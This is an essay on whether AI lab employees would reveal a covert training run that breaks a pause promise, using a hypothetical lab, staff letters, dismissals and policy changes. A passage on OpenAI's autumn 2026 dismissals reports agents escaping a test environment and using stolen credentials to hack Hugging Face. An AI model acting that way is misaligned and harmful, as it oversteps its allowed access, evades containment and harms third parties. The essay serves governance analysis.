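Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, can combine these considerations. Call a lab's staff "concealing" if everyone who knew about a covert run would keep quiet. Suppose, using invented figures, that an observer starts with a 30% probability that a particular lab's staff are concealing. She thinks that in a similar crisis, concealing staff would produce a letter like OpenAI's 90% of the time. She puts the figure for other staff at 60%, because they too might be angry about an unexplained dismissal, afraid for the company or about to sell their shares.

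Out of 1,000 such labs, 300 would have concealing staff, and 270 of those would produce a letter. Of the other 700, 420 would. Concealing staff would therefore account for 270 of the 690 letters, or about 39%. The letter has raised her estimate from 30% to 39%, a real but small change for such a dramatic event.

The result depends mostly on how common such letters would be among staff who wouldn't conceal a run. The table shows her new estimate for different starting points, with the 90% figure for concealing staff unchanged.

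| Chance of a letter from other staff | Starting estimate 10% | Starting estimate 30% | Starting estimate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 25% | 56% | 75% |
| 60% | 14% | 39% | 60% |
| 80% | 11% | 33% | 53% |

Many ordinary workforces might have signed a similar letter in OpenAI's circumstances. An $86 billion share sale was at risk, another employer was offering jobs to everyone, and the board had given no explanation. This makes it hard to believe the assumption behind the top row, that hardly anyone signs such letters except out of deep loyalty to a leader.

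Someone could even argue that the letter should lower the estimate, because staff who organise against their own board within three days don't defer to whoever is formally in charge and might be quicker to expose a broken promise. If staff who would conceal a broken pause would write the letter 60% of the time and other staff 90%, the observer's estimate would fall from 30% to 22%. The argument is weaker because OpenAI's staff defied the board on behalf of their chief executive, and a chief executive is the person most likely to order a covert run.

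The letter is also becoming outdated as evidence about OpenAI's staff. Even if all 770 signers had stayed, they would have made up less than a fifth of the company's staff in 2025. The letter is even weaker evidence about staff at other labs, who have never faced the same choice.

### When staff side with the leader against the overseer

The letter is much better evidence of what could happen after someone reports a violation. OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and they used it. Within about three days of the announcement, 97% of the staff had signed the letter demanding that the directors resign. Altman was back two days later. Microsoft's offer of jobs to the staff and investors' talk of legal action added to the pressure, but the threat of a mass departure was credible enough to make the board's formal power nearly useless.

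Suppose Joan tells Calder's board about the covert run, and the board dismisses the chief executive. The directors want to protect her, so they announce only that he misled them. He spends the weekend phoning staff to say that a few timid directors are about to destroy the company. By Monday most of Calder's staff have signed a letter supporting him. Joan may well sign it too, because a missing name might give her away.

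OpenAI's directors were in a similar position. They had kept their plan from almost everyone except their lawyers because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them. Their strongest evidence came from colleagues who didn't want to be identified with it. Secrecy helped them dismiss Altman but left them with very little to tell the staff afterwards. Sutskever later said that the process had been rushed, the board had been inexperienced, and he hadn't expected employees to feel strongly either way.

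Calder's board would have an important advantage, because a training run uses chips and electricity and leaves records, whereas a pattern of dishonesty is hard to prove without naming the people who saw it. Once the directors knew where to look, they could send in an outside evaluator and publish the findings without mentioning Joan. They would be wise to do that before dismissing anyone, so that the staff heard the evidence before the chief executive's account of it.

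An outside regulator would also be harder to force out. OpenAI's directors had to take the threat seriously because they oversaw only one company, and little of it would have been left if its staff had quit. Calder's employees could also threaten to quit over a regulator's investigation, but they couldn't force the regulator to resign, and if it had authority over the whole industry, it would still oversee them at another lab.

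## What AI lab staff have done since 2024

Since 2024, AI lab staff have publicly disagreed with their employers far more often than OpenAI's 2023 letter would suggest. They have acted in four ways: advocating policies, protesting internally, resigning with a warning, and disclosing confidential facts. Only disclosure would expose a covert training run, because an engineer can sign a petition, argue with an executive or resign with a warning without revealing anything about what her company is training.

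### Petitioning for a slowdown

In July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signers on the day it came out (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later reached 1,171. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but they did not ask any company to pause.

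About a tenth of OpenAI's staff signed the statement. Korbak, Wang and Balesni put the number at 394 in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and the company had roughly 4,000 employees in 2025. The share is lower if OpenAI has grown since. The statement's website gives no totals by company, so Anthropic's share is unknown, but it must be below about 15%. The other 777 signers would make up that much of its staff if they all worked there, and many of them work at Google or Meta. Almost twice as many OpenAI employees signed the 2023 letter, when the staff was about a fifth as large.

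The difference is weak evidence of how many people agreed with each document. In 2023, OpenAI staff thought the company might collapse within days. Nobody there risked anything by ignoring a petition to the US government, and some may never have read it.

An employee's signature on *Pacing the Frontier* is also weak evidence that she would act against her leaders. The signers include Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, and the chief scientist of Meta AI. In September, Amodei publicly called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). An employee who signed in July was therefore taking a position that her own chief executive already held or would hold within weeks.

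How the signers would react if their own lab broke a pause is hard to predict. They want a real option to slow down, so they might be angrier than most about cheating. But the statement also says that every company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, added in a comment that nobody is willing to stop unilaterally. Someone who believes this might forgive a lab for breaking a pause she never thought it could keep.

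### The dispute over Greg Brockman's donations

In 2023, OpenAI's staff demanded Greg Brockman's return along with Altman's, but by 2026 many of them were opposing him politically. Brockman, still the company's president, wanted Alex Bores to lose a congressional primary in New York that June because Bores supported states' right to regulate AI safety. OpenAI employees gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups backing him, according to *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* (Pho and Waldron, 2026).

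Some researchers openly criticised a pro-AI political group that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was funding. He then scrapped plans to give it another $25 million, according to Curi (2026) in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*. Drawing on internal Slack messages, Lovely (2026) credits the staff with changing his mind in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*.

Employees also told Curi that they had helped push OpenAI away from resisting regulation. The company recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, an independent auditing bill in California. OpenAI's spokesperson welcomed the internal debate but said that what the company sees in its own technology ultimately drives its policy. Executives had other reasons to change position, including a political backlash against AI, so it is unclear how much of the change the staff caused.

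Lab staff have unusual leverage because the best researchers are extremely scarce. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives have to prioritise safety and accept regulation to keep them. That leverage could stop a covert run without anyone reporting it. Suppose Calder's run depends on four researchers it can't replace, and two of them say they will leave unless the run ends. The chief executive might end it that afternoon. The public would be safer but would never learn that Calder had broken its promise, and Calder could try again with more compliant staff.

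This kind of pressure depends on staff knowing what their leaders are doing. Brockman's position was public, so thousands of colleagues could object to it and find out that others agreed. At Calder, only the fifty people on the project know it exists. Management chose them, and they can't post about it on the company's Slack.

### People who left with a warning

In June 2024, thirteen current and former lab employees published the "right to warn" letter that Achiam criticised, which VentureBeat reprinted in full. The signers asked companies to drop any ban on criticism about risk, support open criticism, and set up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

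That last request comes close to what Joan would need. The letter also pointed out that ordinary whistleblower protection focuses on illegal activity. This gap affects her directly, because breaking a voluntary pause may be legal. But the signers were asking for permission to disclose, and Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* points out that they alleged recklessness and gave few details.

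The four signers who still worked at OpenAI all stayed anonymous. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any lab to sign by name, and he said he had nothing in particular to warn about there or at Anthropic, where he used to work. Two years later, 394 OpenAI employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Speaking about risk had probably become safer by then, although it also helped that the chief scientist signed.

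The table shows four people who left a lab and criticised it or the industry afterwards.

| Person | Departure | Equity given up or put at risk | Complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Resigned from OpenAI, April 2024 | Vested equity, which he expected to lose by refusing the exit terms | OpenAI never shifted towards safety as he had hoped |
| Jan Leike | Resigned from OpenAI, May 2024 | Unknown | Safety came second to products, and his team lacked resources |
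| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Dismissed by OpenAI, spring 2024 | Close to $1 million, by refusing the exit terms | OpenAI had weak security and broke a promise of computing power |
| Jacob Coxon | Resigned from Anthropic, September 2026 | All his Anthropic equity, two months before any vested | Companies under pressure to race will cut corners |

Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit papers is good evidence that a large financial stake doesn't silence everyone. He had 60 days to sign or lose equity he had already earned. He and his wife decided that his freedom to criticise the company mattered more. He apparently kept the equity, but he couldn't have known that when he refused.

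Kokotajlo complained that OpenAI had not invested in safety as he had hoped, not that it had broken a promise. He had urged Altman to shift the company towards safety and said that Altman seemed to agree, but little happened. An employee who discovers a covert training run has a more definite complaint but is much less free to make it. Although Kokotajlo refused a ban on criticism, he would still have been bound by whatever confidentiality terms he accepted when he joined.

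The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reports that OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, a colleague who worked on AI reasoning. Aschenbrenner says the alleged leak was a document of safety ideas that he had shared with outside researchers for feedback, after removing anything confidential. When he asked what the secret was, he says, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI in 2027 or 2028, a date he regarded as public. He could keep his equity if he signed the exit papers, so his refusal, like Kokotajlo's, had a definite financial cost.

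Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months, and staff there have to stay for six before any equity vests, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. He wrote in his resignation post that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Leaving without Anthropic equity made his warning more believable, and he pointed out that he had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. He still owns equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, but an industry-wide scare would presumably hurt those shares.

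Reports differ on what he accused Anthropic of. Curi writes that he "publicly blasted" the company's safety practices, but he told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors and was worried about what pressure might lead it to do later. His own words are the better guide, so his resignation is better read as a warning about the future. He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help staff justify pushing ahead. His first-hand account suggests that the belief that rivals are racing circulates inside a lab.

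Several people who still worked at Anthropic endorsed his concerns, according to Curi. This is encouraging because they agreed with him publicly despite having equity and colleagues to think about, though they didn't have to reveal a secret.

### A promise of computing power

None of these departures produced evidence that a lab was secretly training in breach of a pause. The closest complaint involved a different kind of safety commitment, OpenAI's 2023 promise to give its new Superalignment team 20% of the company's computing power. The team's job was to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after its leaders, Leike and Ilya Sutskever, had left, according to The Next Web. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". According to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI*, he also said the team had been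 starved of resources.

Aschenbrenner says outright that OpenAI broke the promise, though the promise's wording makes this less certain. OpenAI had pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, to be spent over four years. Leike left ten months into that period, when an even spread would have given the team about 21% of the promised amount. But OpenAI could answer that it never promised an even spread and had until 2027 to deliver.

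This resembles the problem of recognising a covert run, because only people on the team could see how much computing power they were getting. Leike and Aschenbrenner complained publicly only after they had left, when the promise was up to ten months old. A large training run could easily finish in that time. Their evidence was also easier to talk about than Joan's, because saying that your team was short of computers reveals much less than saying which cluster is training a forbidden model.

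In 2025, a group of former OpenAI employees that included Kokotajlo filed a court brief accusing the company of abandoning its nonprofit roots and betraying the mission that had attracted them, Fortune reports. Several of them also signed an open letter opposing OpenAI's plan to escape the nonprofit's control. They alleged a broken commitment and took it outside the company, as a person reporting a covert run would. However, OpenAI's restructuring was public, so they did not have to reveal it.

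### OpenAI's dismissals in autumn 2026

The clearest recent test of what happens to staff who share information with outsiders began with an accident that OpenAI revealed in July 2026. A large group of its agents had got out of a test environment and used stolen login details to hack into Hugging Face, a hub where developers share AI models (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). OpenAI asked METR, the evaluation group that Beth Barnes runs, to investigate independently. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, and Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. METR published a detailed report in late August.

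About a month later, between 28 September and 1 October, OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on its safety team. The company confirmed the dismissals on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). The three published their letter on 8 October. OpenAI publicly defended its decision the next day, and some accounts give the impression that the dismissals happened then. But its statement that day, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), said it had parted ways with the three "last week", which began on Monday 28 September.

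OpenAI says an investigation found that the safety team members it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Forlini that there had been a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but it has not said what the violations were (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

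The three give different accounts of why OpenAI dismissed them. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He says talking to METR was his job. Wang says the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department never did. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues deny being the source for an article in The Information about whether OpenAI could still monitor its Astra model.

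These accounts may be less contradictory than they look. Korbak could have sent METR something that OpenAI's rules didn't allow while believing that his role covered it. Wang's access to the email could have been authorised at first and become a violation later. A lab has good reasons to control its secrets, and dismissing someone for a serious breach isn't retaliation just because the person works on safety. But neither side is neutral, and OpenAI has published no evidence that would let an outsider judge.

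The effect on other staff is much the same whoever is right. If OpenAI's account is correct but its reasons stay secret, a colleague who talks to METR still can't tell which conversations are safe. Korbak and colleagues write that "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". An evaluator working on site would otherwise be one of the easiest people for Joan to approach. But if someone authorised to talk to an evaluator can lose his job over how he did it, an engineer with no authorisation has reason to be more nervous.

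According to their letter, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive material before sharing documents outside the company, and Aschenbrenner says he had done the same with the document that OpenAI called a leak. OpenAI still dismissed both over information handling. Their accounts are one-sided, but if they are accurate, following something like Achiam's rule didn't protect their jobs. Joan couldn't follow the rule anyway, because the fact she needs to report is the sensitive material.

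After their dismissal, the three wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and published the letter within about ten days. They said that the company's mission had been central to their lives, which fits the view that committed staff are the ones who object. But they say they had not leaked anything. In the letter, they defend their conduct, ask OpenAI to keep working with outside auditors, and protest how the lab treats people who talk to evaluators. The letter doesn't show what any of them would do about a covert run.

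### Confidential facts that reached journalists

Some people have passed on internal information, almost all of them anonymously. The Information published an article on Astra on 1 September 2026, and someone probably leaked the information for it, whether Korbak, Wang and Balesni or someone else. Lovely obtained internal OpenAI messages about the Brockman dispute. On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their companies' unreleased models had become too powerful to release safely. *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking* (Marcus, 2026) quotes the reporter's summary, which cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates.

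These are better evidence than any petition of whether staff would reveal a covert run, because they concern things the companies hadn't announced, including unreleased models in the Axios story. If Calder's staff talked as freely, a journalist might hear about the April run quite soon.

How soon someone would talk depends on how many people stayed quiet, which the Axios story doesn't establish. If 25 employees talked to Axios, that would be about one in 370 of the staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, who together number at least 9,300. If each of the fifty people on Calder's project had the same chance of talking, and decided independently, the chance that at least one would talk would be about 13%. But most of the 9,300 probably knew little about the debates. If only 1,000 did know something, then 2.5% of them talked, and the chance for Calder's project rises to about 72%.

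There are reasons to adjust in both directions. Some of Axios's sources may not have been employees. Others may have spoken with their employer's approval, since a rumour that a model is frighteningly powerful can be good publicity. Marcus allows that some of the alarm may be PR. A source is also much harder to identify among hundreds of colleagues who know about a debate than among fifty people who signed a special confidentiality form. But an outright lie to the public might upset people who would never leak an internal disagreement.

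### How much has changed since 2023

OpenAI's staff are no longer united behind their leaders, if they ever were. Employees have funded a candidate whom the company's president, Greg Brockman, opposed, and they criticised Brockman's donations until he changed his plans. Most employees joined after the 2023 letter, so the staff is partly a different group of people. But neither that letter nor public disagreement about regulation is good evidence of whether staff would hide or reveal a violation. An engineer could think Brockman's politics are terrible and still keep Calder's secret because her shares haven't vested or she likes her team.

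Anthropic's staff look more united. Pho and Waldron describe its workers and executives as walking "in lockstep" in their political giving. Such unity might make a covert run easier to hide there, since people who regard their leaders as the careful ones are more likely to accept an explanation from them. But the giving might mean only that both groups want regulation. The colleagues who endorsed Coxon's warning were willing to embarrass the company, and Curi reports that researchers complicated its attempt to make a deal with the Pentagon.

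Managers can use open dissent, like a missing name on the 2023 letter, to decide whom to keep off a secret project. The Straits Times reports that Korbak, Wang and Balesni had all posted regularly about AI safety in the weeks before OpenAI dismissed them. A chief executive planning a secret training run would be very unlikely to have included them.

Suppose a lab has 4,000 employees, 400 of whom would report a covert run if they learned of it. If management picked a team of fifty at random, it would almost certainly include at least one of the 400. If 300 of them have made their views obvious online and management excludes them, the chance of including at least one of the other 100 is still about 75%. Management would have to identify nearly all of the potential reporters to make a report unlikely. If only ten stayed hidden, the chance would fall to about 13%. Employees who have never signed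 or posted anything may therefore be the most likely to expose a covert run, because they are the ones who might be asked to work on it.

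## The argument that racing rivals justify a covert run

Some insiders might keep quiet about a covert run because they think it is right. Calder's leaders have told Joan's team that a rival lab never stopped training. If she believes them, she could reason like this:

1. Rivals are still training, or will cheat on any pause they join.
2. It would be worse for the world if one of them took the lead than if Calder did.
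3. Calder's run will stop that from happening.
4. The run has to be secret to work.
5. Preventing the worse outcome matters more than keeping the promise.

Joan would conclude that the run is justified and that reporting it would do harm. Each claim has some merit, and lab leaders have publicly defended some of them. But her conclusion depends on all five, and it is hard to believe both that rivals are already racing and that Calder's run has to be secret.

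### Whether rivals are racing

Labs are under pressure to keep going. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on who could slow AI development, cites an estimate that Anthropic alone entered computing deals worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A company with commitments that large can't easily stop. According to Semafor, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company can slow down by itself without help from regulators.

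Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) likens this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which all would do better by stopping together but each gains by carrying on. Holden Karnofsky, who led the latest rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy, is more pessimistic. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he writes that some companies not far behind the leaders would see one lab's pause as "an opportunity rather than a warning".

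But a rival's motive for cheating isn't evidence that it cheated. Karnofsky also says it is very hard for Anthropic to know what precautions its competitors take, or even how capable their unreleased models are. Calder's chief executive probably doesn't know much more. Joan should ask him how he found out that the rival never stopped, because a leaked training log is much better evidence than a recruiter's gossip.

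Fortune (2026) reported in early September that OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken steps to pause training. Both have delayed training again since then. These pauses are short, but they are evidence against the idea that no lab ever slows down.

The belief that China is racing is also open to dispute. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view that the US-China race began as "a fiction" and that many of the people promoting it stand to benefit. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even if China isn't racing now, it may feel compelled to start if the story of a race becomes widely believed. Labs could make the same mistake about each other. If Calder trains in secret because of a false rumour that a rival is doing so, and the rival hears of it, the rival may start too.

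### Whose lead would be worse

Some labs are more careful than others, so it could matter a great deal which one is ahead. Anthropic gives this as a reason for existing. In a passage quoted by Lawfare, it calls its work "a calculated bet" that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier. Lab leaders make a similar argument about countries. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) reports that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei both say a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do.

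Calder's staff are poorly placed to compare their own lab with its rivals, because they know their colleagues as thoughtful people and the rivals mostly through rumours and product launches. If five labs each believe they are the most careful, at least four of them are wrong. Joan can't tell from her own sincerity whether Calder is the exception, because the staff of the other four are probably sincere too.

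The covert run also weakens the case for trusting Calder, because the lab has broken its promise and is lying about it. If Joan heard that a rival had done this, she would probably take it as proof that the rival shouldn't be in the lead.

The argument about democracy applies only if the rival is in an authoritarian country. If the rival is another American lab, Joan needs some other reason to think its lead would be worse.

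### Whether the run would help

A lab that falls behind may lose influence over what happens next. *Who Can Say No?* points out that a company that paused alone could lose years of work without making the world safer. Karnofsky thinks the leader in a race is the most credible party to propose a draw. Amodei told ChinaTalk that if the United States and China were neck and neck, basically nothing would stop either from pushing ahead. On this view, Calder has to stay ahead to be able to slow things down later.

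A secret lead is much less useful for this. Calder can't use a model it denies having to offer a rival a draw. It also can't publish safety research on the model, warn the government about what the model can do, or release it to earn money, at least until it is ready to explain where the model came from.

The run could even help the rival. Calder paused because nobody had approved its security. If that security is poor, the rival might steal the successor and catch up without training anything.

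Another dangerous project also adds to the total risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models labs that compete for a commercial prize when a catastrophe at any one of them would ruin them all. In its main example, the risk of catastrophe is 75.0% if the labs race and 4.1% if they coordinate. Adding more labs to the race raises the total risk in the cases the paper calculates. The percentages depend on the model's assumptions, but they illustrate how much less one lab's restraint achieves than a rule for everyone. This helps explain why Joan might think Calder's pause was futile, but it doesn't follow that a covert run would make anyone safer.

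Some invented numbers illustrate how sure Joan would need to be that the rival is cheating. Suppose that if it is, Calder's run lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 30% to 25%, because a more careful lab keeps up. If the rival is honest, the run raises the chance from 5% to 15%, because Calder's project is itself dangerous and its discovery could end the rival's pause. Since the ten-point increase is twice the five-point reduction, the run reduces the overall risk only if Joan is more than two-thirds sure that the rival is cheating. If the reduction were only two points, she would need to be more than 83% sure.

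Calder may also have less to fear from a pause than its leaders say. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from an estimate that the United States has ten times as much computing power as China. Safety laws that added 1–2% to the cost of training would reduce this advantage only to about 9.8 times. A pause would set Calder back far more than such laws, and an American rival close behind could still overtake it, but a few months' delay would not necessarily give China the lead.

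There are also lawful ways to hold back a foreign rival. In Senate testimony setting out Anthropic's views, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China's ruling party close the gap. If that is right, export controls would slow a rival more than a secret project at one lab would, without requiring anyone to lie.

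### How many lab staff believe this

Nobody seems to have published a survey asking lab staff whether they think rivals would cheat on a pause. AIWI, a nonprofit that works on protections for AI employees, has invited staff at six companies to take an anonymous survey about barriers to speaking up, but it doesn't seem to have published any results.

The best available evidence is *Pacing the Frontier*, whose signers agreed that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. A copy of the signatory list from 28 July shows 533 signers from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi, 2026) quotes an estimate that Anthropic's signers made up just under a tenth of its staff. People who didn't sign may believe in the race at least as strongly, since someone determined to win has little reason to ask for a way to slow down.

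Seventy signers had left public comments by then, and some of the comments touch on Joan's argument. Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic wrote, "We can't do this unless everyone does." Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its edge and not slow down while competitors advance. Alex Zhao, also of OpenAI, thought coordination between American labs was feasible and was much more worried about an arms race with China. But Michael Thiessen of Google wrote that China had shown a desire to collaborate on safety. Jeff Klingner, also of Google, thought coordination would become possible once people in each country saw that people in the other wanted to slow down too.

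These comments suggest that worry about rivals is common, at least among people who want the option of a slowdown. They are much weaker evidence that staff would accept a covert run. Zhao and Moore both worry about foreign competition, but Moore's answer is an internationally coordinated, enforceable slowdown. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that the idea of "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" given the stakes.

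### Why the run would have to be secret

A lab that breaks a pause has a sound strategic reason to hide it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms that have agreed to slow down but can see each other's internal AI systems only after a delay. The longer the delay, the bigger the lead a firm can build before its rival responds, and the more attractive breaking the agreement becomes. If Calder announced that it had started training again, its rivals could respond the same day.

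However, this reason is hard to reconcile with the claim that rivals are already racing. If they are, an announcement would do Calder little harm, because its rivals are already not holding back. Secrecy is most useful when rivals have stopped, but in that case the main excuse for the run is false.

Joan's managers could reply that one rival is cheating while others are honest. A secret run would let Calder keep up with the cheating rival without giving the honest labs a reason to restart. This is a better argument, but it works only while the run stays hidden. It also doesn't apply if Calder paused alone, since no other lab's pause would then depend on Calder's promise.

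Calder has other reasons to prefer secrecy. While people believe in the pause, Calder can keep the trust of regulators, praise from journalists and perhaps a higher share price. Joan should be suspicious of a plan to save the world that also benefits her employer in these ways.

A lab that can no longer justify its pause can say so and withdraw. Anthropic did something close to this in February 2026.

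### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause alone

Anthropic's original policy, published in September 2023, required stricter safeguards for more capable models. PC Gamer quotes the company as saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it couldn't keep up with the necessary safety procedures.

The promise always had exceptions. As Williams and Freund explain, the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version was broader and allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic said it would then press the US government to regulate.

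On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped the pause commitment. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a collective action problem, in which the danger depends on what every developer does, so one company can't contain it alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation had "not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

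In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons why the old approach had stopped working:

- Tests couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either.
- The political climate had turned against regulation, so the company couldn't count on governments to bring other developers into line.
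- One company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. The research organisation RAND had judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need government help.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", and that commitments by one company made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Futurism reports.

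Karnofsky, who had pushed for the change for about a year, thought the old promise was also distorting the company's judgement. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it might have to stop for years. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that its models weren't that capable or that its safeguards were on track, though he didn't think the company had made any unreasonable calls. He also expected that pausing alone would make Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist" and help its rivals raise money and recruit. He thought it might still be right in some future circumstances, but he couldn't define them well enough to commit to a pause in advance.

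Critics thought Anthropic had gone back on its word. In a reply to Karnofsky's post, one recalled more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding, and called the change a "meaningful breaking of a promise". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that some outsiders now consider labs' safety commitments worthless. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause alone.

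Williams and Freund are more sympathetic. They accept that the collective action problem is real, and they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They think the company could have kept the promise and paused, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the last option because it is more honest. But they say that if the problem really is collective, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

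Calder chose a fourth option, which was to break the promise secretly while maintaining it in public. Its leaders could quote almost everything Anthropic said about competitors, but none of it supports hiding the run. When Anthropic changed its policy, critics could object, regulators could take note and other labs could reconsider their plans. Anthropic also publishes earlier versions of the policy, usually with the changes marked. Calder's critics can't respond to its decision because they don't know about it.

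METR had made the same distinction in 2023, in guidance that Karnofsky quotes. It accepted much of Joan's argument about rivals, but not that it justified secrecy. METR suggested that a careful lab might sometimes keep scaling if the danger from other developers was unacceptably high and the lab had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. But the lab would have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was doing so and that its scaling was no longer safe.

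Once a company has announced a change to its promise to pause, an insider has no hidden violation to report. The change can still be a mistake, and a promise that the company can revise whenever it likes isn't worth much.

### What a broken promise costs

If the danger is as great as many lab staff think, it seems odd to worry about breaking a promise. Most people would break one to save a single life, and Joan may believe that millions of lives are at stake. Few moral views would require her to let a catastrophe happen in order to keep a public promise.

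The promise matters mainly because other people have acted on it. A regulator may have dropped plans for inspections, a competitor may have paused because Calder did, and engineers may have turned down other jobs to work at a lab they thought would stop. They all bear some of the risk of the covert run, and Calder has taken away their chance to protect themselves. An open withdrawal would disappoint them, but it would let them change their plans.

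If a covert run were discovered, later pauses would also be harder to arrange. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites Chinese experts who already see American calls for a slowdown as a way to contain China and preserve a US lead. Proof that an American lab had faked its pause would make that view much more persuasive, and the next lab to offer a pause might not be believed even if it were honest.

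Even if the run were justified, reporting it wouldn't necessarily do harm. Public exposure could set off a race, but a confidential report to a regulator might not. The regulator could compare Joan's account with what it knew about the rival, and it might decide to inspect both labs. If Calder's case is as strong as its leaders say, they should be able to make it to someone with no financial stake in the company.

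### Four kinds of pause

How convincing the argument is depends on what the other labs have promised and on what Calder could do openly.

| Kind of pause | What insiders know about rivals | Calder's open alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Calder pauses alone | They are training and don't deny it | Announce that it is resuming |
| Several labs pause, with verification | Inspectors have found no violations | Keep the agreement |
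| Several labs pause, but one may be cheating | There is credible evidence but no proof | Demand an inspection or withdraw |
| The law bans training | Foreign rivals may be outside the ban | Seek an exemption or a change in the law |

If Calder pauses alone, Joan can be sure that its rivals are training, because they never promised to stop. She could also reasonably doubt that the pause does any good. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), Paul Christiano expected an enforced global pause to reduce risk significantly but thought a pause in the West alone would have more ambiguous effects. That would be a good reason for Calder to end its pause but a poor reason to fake one, since the company could resume openly without breaking any agreement.

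The argument is weakest under a reciprocal pause in which rivals' compliance is verified, because such a pause would meet the condition that many opponents of a lone pause set. According to International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026), Amodei, for example, thinks the United States should pause only if China does too, and gives this a "very low" chance but says "we should try". A Fudan University account of one proposal describes labs in several countries stopping at the same time, subject to effective verification. *Who Can Say No?* cites a precedent from 1987, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites.

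No inspection catches everything, so under any agreement Joan's managers could say that the rival might be hiding a small project. If that possibility alone justified a covert run, it would justify one at every lab that had signed.

Joan would have the most reason to think the run justified if another lab in a reciprocal pause were credibly suspected of cheating. Suppose Calder and three other labs have agreed to stop, and Calder's security team finds that one of them has made unexplained chip purchases. Doing nothing could give that lab a dangerous lead, but if Calder withdraws, the two honest labs may restart as well. A covert run seems to avoid both problems, so a thoughtful, well-informed engineer could think it justified without being greedy or blindly loyal.

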